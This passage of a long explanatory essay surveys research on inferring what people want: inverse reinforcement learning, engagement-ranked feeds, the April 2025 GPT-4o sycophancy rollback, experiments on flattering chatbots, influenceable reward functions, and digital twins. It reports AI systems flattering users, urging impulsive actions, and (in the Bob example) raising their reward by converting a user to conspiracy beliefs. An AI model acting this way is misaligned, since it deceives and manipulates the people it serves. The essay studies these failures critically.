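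All three models assume a constant discount factor, but people tend to put extra weight on the present, so discounting is an obvious place to improve the models. Skalse and Abate considered other forms of discounting in a 2025 paper, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets a person's foresight vary with her situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about the world. It examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, given the agent's behaviour so far.

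Better algorithms can't make up for a wrong theory of how a person chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors caused by limited data or a limited network from errors caused by a wrong theory of how the agent chooses. With a wrong theory, the method still produces a definite reward function, but that function may not be the agent's own, and more data would only make the AI more certain of it.

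Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* connects their work to machine learning. According to the paper, a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards and wrong predictions about changed circumstances. The paper also cites a 2021 result that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour. An AI might therefore correctly predict how the news reader would respond to certain changes in her feed without knowing her goals, but it would need to know them to decide which of those changes would be good for her.

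## What happens when an AI optimises clicks and ratings

Developers of news feeds and chatbots usually train the system to get more of a signal that is easy to record, such as a click or a thumbs-up, rather than trying to infer a full reward function for each user. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe this as optimising for revealed preferences, because it treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the tweet.

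### Two selves and one feed

Many people regret the time they spend on online platforms. A common explanation is that platforms care more about advertising revenue than about their users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform that judged its users' welfare by their engagement could harm them even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

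Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self. Each item in the feed tempts the impulsive self with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. When that happens, the user moves on to the next item before the deliberate self can object. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead.

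A session therefore has two phases. The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. After that, only temptation keeps her there, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each. If she opens the app at all:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p lengthens the session and lowers her welfare. Her deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and it refuses once it expects her welfare to be negative.

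Suppose each item takes the news reader five minutes, with v = 3 and W = 1. Her deliberate self wants nine items on average, or 45 minutes, so q is 8/9. The table shows what happens as the platform selects more tempting items.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she reads only because they tempt her | Minutes a day | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 65 | 14 |
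| 0.929 | 13 | 110 | 5 |
| 0.947 | 18 | 135 | 0 |
| 0.95 | – | 0 (she deletes the app) | 0 |

The platform records the minutes but not her welfare. Its engineers would see her usage triple and then stop without warning. This is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain why heavy users suddenly quit. Better content could also have produced the 110 minutes, and the platform can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone. If the articles were good enough for her deliberate self to want 22 of them, and nothing tempted her to stay longer, her welfare would be 44 instead of 5.

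Temptation can be good for her if more tempting items are also somewhat more valuable. Suppose v = 3 + p. Her welfare then rises from 18 to 22 as her reading time grows from 45 to 55 minutes. Beyond that it falls, reaching zero at about 178 minutes, where a platform that maximised her time would stop. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to 55 minutes.

### Three ways to rank the same tweets

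The model explains how engagement can diverge from welfare, but not how often it does. Milli and colleagues looked for this divergence on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States and used their browsers to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then assessed all of these tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

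The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it already reflects whom a user follows. If angry tweets were common only because people followed angry accounts, both feeds would show them equally often. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied within the chronological feed.

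| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the readers felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking. But the political tweets it selected were much angrier, and users wanted them less. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes another experiment by Twitter's team, with about 2 million users, in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones but did not seem to amplify extreme groups. A ranking that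 shows people more partisan tweets therefore doesn't necessarily show them more tweets from extremists.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly 20 tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side, and less hostile by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed.

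A ranking by stated preference may thus follow a person's wishes more closely but still show her mostly people who agree with her. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content and avoided this side effect. Unlike the results in the table, those for this third feed are exploratory. The pool of tweets was also small, and engagement ranking had selected about half of it, so civil tweets from the other side may have been too rare for users to choose. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

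### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chatbot developers often ask users to rate answers. These ratings can mislead developers as clicks can, though rating an answer seems more deliberate than clicking. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

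OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

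Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

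Thumbs-up data may not have been the only cause of the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can fail. Both views can be right if the two ratings carry different information. For example, a thumbs-down on a wrong train time identifies a mistake, but a thumbs-up on "you were right to quit your job" may show only that the user enjoyed reading it.

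### Why flattery gets good ratings

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. But their ratings can favour flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong.

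In one experiment reported in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told half the chatbots to treat the user's actions as justified and the other half to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

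The preprint offers two explanations. The first is that people like to think of themselves as decent, and flattery confirms this without requiring them to change. The second is that many don't recognise it as flattery. Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical one. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, so users had less reason to notice what it left out.

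However, the experiment compares flattery with disapproval, and people may dislike a chatbot that always finds them at fault. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) instead compares a more sycophantic chatbot with a standard one. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then talked to the standard chatbot, talked to one told to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chatbot.

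The standard chatbot was sycophantic too. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. But it still moved people away from their initial leanings, which brought the two camps' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% expected the opposite. The chatbot probably brought the camps closer because it also gave people useful information, and they did become more accurate on questions with a correct answer. More flattery weakened the effect, but even the very sycophantic version did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

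Participants also found the very sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Both sets of results make sense if people like some agreement but not much more than current chatbots already give. The subject may also matter, because a quarrel with a friend threatens someone's self-image more than an investment does. If people do like only limited agreement, training on ratings would make a blunt model more flattering, but only up to a point. That limit may not prevent harm, since the users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like an update that the company soon judged harmful.

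### Changing the person who gives the score

Using a feed or chatbot every day may also change what someone wants, and the system could then get a better score by changing her tastes than by serving her existing tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the AI's actions affect the person's reward function.

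In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives every later one a score of +100. After three steps, the total is

−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

By Bob's original standards, the same three steps are worth −300. An AI that maximises his reactions over three or more steps will convert him, even though nobody told it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have a similar incentive, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

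The obvious solution is to choose a different version of the person to give the score, but each choice has its own problem:

- If Bob scores everything at the end, converting him pays off even faster, because the objection he had at the start no longer counts. Training chatbots on ratings of finished answers is similar, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models learn to flatter people or hide information from them.
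- If the person scores everything by the preferences he has at the start, he can't outgrow them. A therapy chatbot would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed on the first day. It can also make him miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an AI pushes him to become one and keeps him at it after he has come to hate it.
- If the AI may act only when every possible version of the person would prefer this to inaction, it is safe but often useless. With Bob, it could do nothing at all.

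Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, which gets attention now but loses trust later. Planning further ahead would correct this, but it would also let the system benefit from changing people, as with Bob, whose conversion benefits the system only from the third step. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for slowly making people easier to satisfy.

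There is less evidence for lasting changes like these than for immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues cite a large study of Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title among people who had 12 sessions over three weeks. If other researchers can replicate this result, flattering chatbots may become more attractive partly because they make friends seem less appealing.

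In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should set limits on that influence. They propose that an AI should improve a person's well-being only in ways that she would still endorse at the end and that keep her urges, goals and values from conflicting too much. For example, a feed could help the news reader develop a taste for long articles if she was later glad of it.

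Requiring a person's later endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he approves of what the AI did to him. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, which should rule this out, but someone has to define manipulation. They present their mathematics as a starting point for further work, so it is too early to say whether anyone could measure these quantities in a real person.

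### Is it paternalistic to overrule a click?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the user's actual ones. A critic could reply that the news reader is an adult who knows what late nights do to her, and that a company has no right to overrule her based on its view of what she really wants. The company could also be wrong about her. Her Sunday plan may be only what she thinks she ought to want, and an engineer who finds politics tiresome might mistake her interest in it for an impulse.

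One answer is that the company influences her whatever it does. Kanwal and Tran point out that every design makes some actions easier and others harder, and that when a feed starts the next video by itself, the company has already made a decision for her. This is true, but a company that can't avoid influencing her still isn't entitled to do so in any way it likes.

How easily she can disagree matters more. A feed that locks after 45 minutes overrules her, while one that pauses and asks whether she wants to continue only interrupts her impulsive self so that her deliberate self can decide. If she wants 110 minutes, she can still have them with a few taps. Users can also make some of these choices in advance. For example, Twitter let people switch to the chronological feed, and OpenAI promised more control over ChatGPT's personality. But most people never tell a platform what they want, so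 its default settings still matter a great deal.

Reducing flattery is easier to defend than limiting someone's reading time. Suppose a person asks for an honest opinion, gets flattery, and rates it highly because she believes it is objective. Her rating, like Romeo's choice to die, rests on a false belief, so it doesn't show what she would prefer if she knew the truth. Correcting the flattery gives her what she asked for, and she can still ask for praise if she wants it. The case for showing her fewer hostile tweets rests at least partly on the interests of the people those tweets attack, so it doesn't depend on any claim about her true preferences.

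The hardest cases arise when a person has asked the AI to overrule her later requests. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or break its earlier promise to her. Respect for her autonomy seems to favour the new request, provided she changed her mind by herself. But suppose the assistant had spent months soothing her worries about her health, because it had learned that this made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. It would then have partly caused her request, and could hardly justify ordering the food as simply respecting her choice.

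## How well language models predict a particular person

Clicks and ratings record how people react to what a system shows them. Another approach is to give a language model a lot of material about one person, such as interviews, survey answers or old messages, and have it answer questions as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. If the news reader had one, the company that runs her feed could ask it whether she would like the feed to stop after 45 minutes. Researchers can check a twin's answers by asking the person the same questions, and several groups have done so on a large scale.

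### Three ways to build a twin

The simplest way to have a model predict a particular person is to put material about them into the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews, which averaged about 6,500 words. The model itself stays the same, so anyone can read and correct the information it is given about the person. But prompts can be only so long, and long ones are expensive.

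Ten years of messages won't fit into most prompts, so a builder may use retrieval, which searches the archive for passages that resemble the current conversation and adds only those to the prompt. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a twin of their lead author from an archive of 434,085 messages. They split the archive into short pieces, and the system looked up the 50 most relevant ones for every reply. Retrieval can miss a passage that matters but doesn't resemble the conversation. A message about a grandmother's last years might explain why someone refuses to sell a house, even if it never mentions the house.

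A builder can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the person's writing. This is behavioural cloning, with her writing as the recorded behaviour. It can capture habits that nobody thought to describe, but no one can inspect a fine-tuned model and find the line that caused a wrong answer.

Wellyanto and colleagues describe two other studies that compared these methods. In one, fine-tuning imitated people better than prompting did. The other found that fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style, while methods based on retrieval or memory were better at personal opinions and preferences. If the second result holds generally, the method that best imitates how a person chats may not be the best one for finding out what she wants.

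### A twin built by hand

The writer Alexey Turchin (2024), in *Sideloading*, describes how he built a twin of himself with a very long prompt. He took the word "sideloading" from a novel by Greg Egan. Unlike uploading, it requires no brain scan, only a willing subject who keeps correcting the model. His procedure goes roughly like this:

1. List the core facts about yourself, preferably several hundred, starting with those that best predict your behaviour. Your age and native language predict a lot, and the name of an old teacher very little. Add a dated biography and short descriptions of close friends and relatives.
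2. Put diaries and minor memories in a second file and chat logs, as examples of your style, in a third.
3. Write general instructions, which Turchin calls a prompt-loader. About 30 rules tell the model how to use the files, to reason before it answers, and to show the character's thoughts and actions as well as his words.
4. Place the character in an ordinary situation, such as a call from a close friend. Turchin found that extreme events produce behaviour that has little to do with personality.
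5. Ask some standard questions, about school or old relationships for example, and some random ones. Show the more complex answers to a friend.
6. If a fact is wrong, add facts. If the manner is wrong, add examples or a rule such as "be less rude". Then test again.

After about a month, Turchin estimated that his twin got 70% of facts right and captured 20% of what he calls his "vibe", meaning his style and personality. He put its ability to produce original insights at nearly zero. He also estimated that his files held about 1,000 of the 10,000 pages of memories he could write down if he had the time.

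All of these figures are his own estimates. He showed samples to two friends, but he chose the questions and judged most of the answers himself, and he had already written out answers to many of the questions he expected. None of the scores measures whether the twin would make the same decisions he would. He used 2024 models, so a newer model would probably do better with the same files.

His list of failures is more informative than the scores. The twin was often more aggressive and vulgar than he is, which he attributes to the model's stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. On difficult questions it stopped imitating him and answered like an ordinary AI assistant, sometimes with knowledge he doesn't have. In both cases, what the model had learned about people in general influenced its answers more than the files about him did.

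A subject who corrects her own twin will tend to move it towards her picture of herself, which is a drawback when the aim is to capture her values. If the news reader's twin correctly said that it read angry headlines until midnight, she might well mark this as an error, and the next version would say that it reads for half an hour. Turchin also warns that someone who talks to her own twin for long enough may begin to imitate it.

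### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment tested whether an AI agent predicts a person's 13 later choices better from her 13 earlier choices or from an instruction she wrote. Participants could see their earlier choices while writing the instruction. They had a reason to write it carefully because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent picked for them.

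| What the agent had to go on | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices with a fairly obvious best option | 68% |
| The participant's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The choices improved predictions more than the instruction did, but the difference was only three percentage points, or less than half a choice out of 13. Most of the 74% came from the model's general knowledge of how people choose. Compared with the agent that had no personal data, the instruction added six points and the choices added nine.

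An agent that saw only two of the person's choices did as well as one with the written instruction, as long as both choices came from the harder questions. Almost everyone answers the easy questions the same way, so those answers reveal little about a particular person.

The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Instructions that an AI wrote from a participant's choices worked about as well as the choices themselves, so an adequate written description was possible. The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' averaged 239.

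Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Suppose someone prefers a certain €30 to an 80% chance of €40, but prefers a 20% chance of €40 to a 25% chance of €30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, this should not change which option she prefers, but many people do switch. An instruction to "play it safe" would fit her first choice and contradict her second.

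The experiment included four opportunities for reversals of this kind. Among participants who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent given the instruction, but only 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that choices combine considerations that the person would otherwise have to describe one by one.

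Participants were poor judges of which agent suited them. The agent given the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent given the instruction did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When the researchers asked participants to hand their decisions to one of the agents, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, not significantly more than chance.

An agent can also receive both a person's written instructions and her history, and the two will sometimes conflict. When they did, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instruction 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang link this to differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models. Someone who gives an agent both may therefore be letting a company decide which counts for more, probably without knowing it.

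The experiment can't show which kind of information better captures what people would endorse, because it scores both against later choices. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payout", then gets nervous and takes the safer lottery five times. An agent that follows her instruction loses points on those five choices. On reflection, she might say that the instruction was right and she chose differently because she was nervous, or that she wrote it because it sounded clever. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices differ, for example because of present bias.

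Their lotteries also avoid most of the problems that make choices misleading. Nobody marketed the lotteries, there was no default, and participants saw the average payout and risk of each one. The news reader chooses under very different conditions in the evenings, so an agent that learned from her logs could predict her better than these agents predicted the participants and still learn less about what she wants.

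### What an accuracy of 85% means

Park and colleagues built the best-known digital twins from interviews with 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, test and games.

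An earlier version of the study reported that the twins reproduced people's survey answers with an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, this doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were the same. People don't always repeat their own answers after two weeks, so the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the participants' own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

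If a person repeats 80% of her answers and her digital twin predicts 68% correctly, the normalised accuracy is 85%. Dividing by the repeat rate is reasonable because a twin can't be expected to predict an answer that depends on the person's mood that day, but it also makes uninformative methods look good. The current version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the figures without normalising them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

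| Method | Answers that match the person's | Divided by the person's own consistency | Share of the possible improvement on the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Always give the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
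| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer to each question would give a normalised accuracy of 75%. The last column shows how much of the gap between this baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes, so it is a better guide to how much a twin captures about an individual. Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics closes very little of the gap. An interview closes half of it, survey answers alone close about as much, and the two together close two thirds.

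In their interviews, participants directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The content of the interviews mattered more than the wording. Replacing each transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

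But the two-hour interview did not help the model predict choices in the five games, where money was at stake. Participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin with only demographic facts had an average error of 0.27, and a twin with the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.90, so there were stable individual differences to predict.

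Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The twins also chose too often as if they cared only about their earnings, and more information about the participant did not correct this. Such errors would be serious in an AI that acts for someone. A twin could correctly report that a woman believes in generosity and then donate less of her money than she would, or more.

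Choices were the best predictor of later choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment, while in this experiment statements predicted later statements but not choices about money. The domains differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the evidence on moral dilemmas, in which students' opinions were related to what they said they would do but did little to predict what they did. Researchers will tend to find that interviews work if they test against survey answers, and that behavioural records work if they test against behaviour.

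### High accuracy with little individual information

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, are much more sceptical about twins. They used a public dataset of people who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They made each person's twin by giving a language model all of that person's answers, then ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

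The researchers measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible error is 6, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

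| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy was about 75%, but a model given no information about the person came within 1.4 percentage points of that. The difference in accuracy between using 14 facts and using 500 answers was too small to distinguish from chance. The additional answers improved the correlation more clearly, but it was still low at 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

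An example shows how the two measures can give different results. Five people rate a proposal from 1 to 7, and two methods produce their twins.

| | The person's answer | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| David | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Eva | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy | | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | | none | 1 |

The first method predicts the same answer for everyone, so it contains no information about how Anna differs from Eva. Its predictions are still almost always close, because most people are near the average. The second method is off by two points for everyone but gets every difference between people right, and anyone who noticed the constant error could correct it. The first method would be better for a company that wants to know how popular the proposal is, but an AI that has to act for Eva in particular would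 learn much more from the second.

The size of a correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study reported much higher correlations because it compared answers across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Nearly everybody agrees more strongly with "I want my family to be safe" than with "I enjoy being cheated". A model that predicts the same typical answers for everyone will therefore correlate well with each person across questions, even though it uses no information about that person.

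Digital twins also differ from each other less than people do. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) note in *Synthetic Personalities* that the twins' answers in Peng and colleagues' study varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Models seem to shift their predictions of a person towards the average, or towards the stereotype of that person's group. Turchin noticed this tendency when his own twin became vulgar.

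### Why the studies disagree

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results. They built twins of 500 people from a German panel survey that asks each person hundreds of questions, then tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The highest accuracy was 78.8%, with the model Gemma 4, and the highest correlation across people was 0.59, with the model Qwen 3. That accuracy is only four points higher than Peng and colleagues', but the correlation is three times as high. The two studies used different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model captures individual differences. Similarly, letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation without changing the accuracy.

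The correlation is most likely higher because the held-back questions came from the same survey as the information in the prompt. Knowing someone's job, income and family situation helps a lot in predicting her answers to other questions about her circumstances. Peng and colleagues deliberately tested twins on new studies, and 500 answers about personality and risk may not help much in predicting whether a person will share a particular article. People may also answer unfamiliar questions less consistently, which would limit how accurate any twin could be.

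Better models may explain part of the difference too. Park and colleagues repeated some of Peng and colleagues' tests and compared each twin with the person and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. The twin with demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation on 75% of answers and with the person on 61%. The twin with the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. So a twin can be closer to the individual than to a generic simulation, at least for attitudes that large surveys measure.

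Training on other people's answers can also help. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model on interviews, surveys and answers from other participants, and it matched 75.2% of a new person's survey answers. The same training with demographic facts alone reached 62.2%. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model had a lower error than the other twins, but only because it gave almost everyone the same answer.

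This evidence suggests that a twin could predict quite reliably whether the news reader trusts newspapers or goes to church. It may do worse at predicting whether she would want a new feature that hides comments after ten at night, because that is closer to the questions on which twins have done badly.

### What a person's posts reveal

Interviews and surveys take effort, but many people have already written thousands of posts and messages. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested whether language models could use Facebook posts to fill in a personality questionnaire as the posts' author would. They had the posts and personality scores of 125 people, and also asked the models to fill in the questionnaire without any posts.

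Giving the models a person's posts often did not improve their predictions. On openness to experience, which the questionnaire scores from 1 to 5, Gemma's average error was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. The posts did help for some other combinations of model and trait. For example, Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68. Adding more text did not reliably help either.

An average error can also hide large errors for some people. GPT-4's predictions of openness were off by only 0.50 on average, but by about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores and about 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Half the sample scored 4.25 or more, so a model that predicts high openness for everyone will be right about most people and badly wrong about the rest.

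These were older and mostly small models, and a typical participant had written fewer than 1,000 words, so we can infer little from the results about what a current model could do with a large archive of someone's writing. The difficulty of predicting unusual people is probably more general. When a model has weak evidence about someone, guessing close to the average keeps its errors small overall but makes them larger for people far from the average.

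### Sounding like a person

Other tests measure how well a twin can predict what a person would write. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models a person's history and asked them to pick the person's real reply from four options. GPT-5 chose correctly 71.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 76.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a smaller set of questions that human judges also answered, their majority vote was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 was right 60% of the time.

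Writing the reply was harder than recognising it. GPT-5 wrote its own version, and a judge picked the most fitting reply from that version and three decoys. The judge picked GPT-5's version 48.5% of the time, but the judge was also GPT-5, so human readers might have chosen differently. The social media part of the test used only the cases in which the real reply most resembled the person's earlier posts, so an ordinary reply would probably be harder to identify.

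Models did best on vocabulary and consistent opinions, and worst on tone and remembering facts. The wrong tone could be tolerable in an AI that acts for someone, but poor memory is more serious because an AI that forgets the person's promise to their sister may make a decision the person would never make.

Wellyanto and colleagues set a stricter test, in which friends try to tell the twin from the person it imitates. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players, the target and an impersonator. They discuss an imaginary problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the judge then guesses which player is the target.

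Their twin combined the message archive with a personality test, a description of the author's writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were friends and colleagues who had known him for two to 13 years. When they chose between the twin and one of his friends, they picked the twin as the real author in seven of ten rounds. When they chose between the twin and the author himself, they picked the author in 13 of 20.

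With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The game is also hard without any AI. In a separate study, 30 people played in groups of three who knew each other well, and after ten minutes of chat about an elephant, the judges identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds. Passing the game is therefore weak evidence that a twin resembles the person it copies.

The judges noticed that the twin overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. It also did not push back when a friend called it incompetent, although the author would have. The researchers admit that their instruction to stay on topic may have caused this. People in the all-human study said they recognised each other mostly by word choice, spelling habits, diligence and sociability, and rarely by values or preferences. A twin could therefore win the game even if it misrepresented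 the author's views on everything that matters to them.

Two people who sound alike can vote differently, and a person writes differently to her employer and to her sister without changing her views. Imitating her style therefore mainly helps with drafting emails or deceiving her friends. An AI that decides on her behalf has to predict what she would choose and why, without substituting its own opinions for hers.

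### Predicting what a patient would choose

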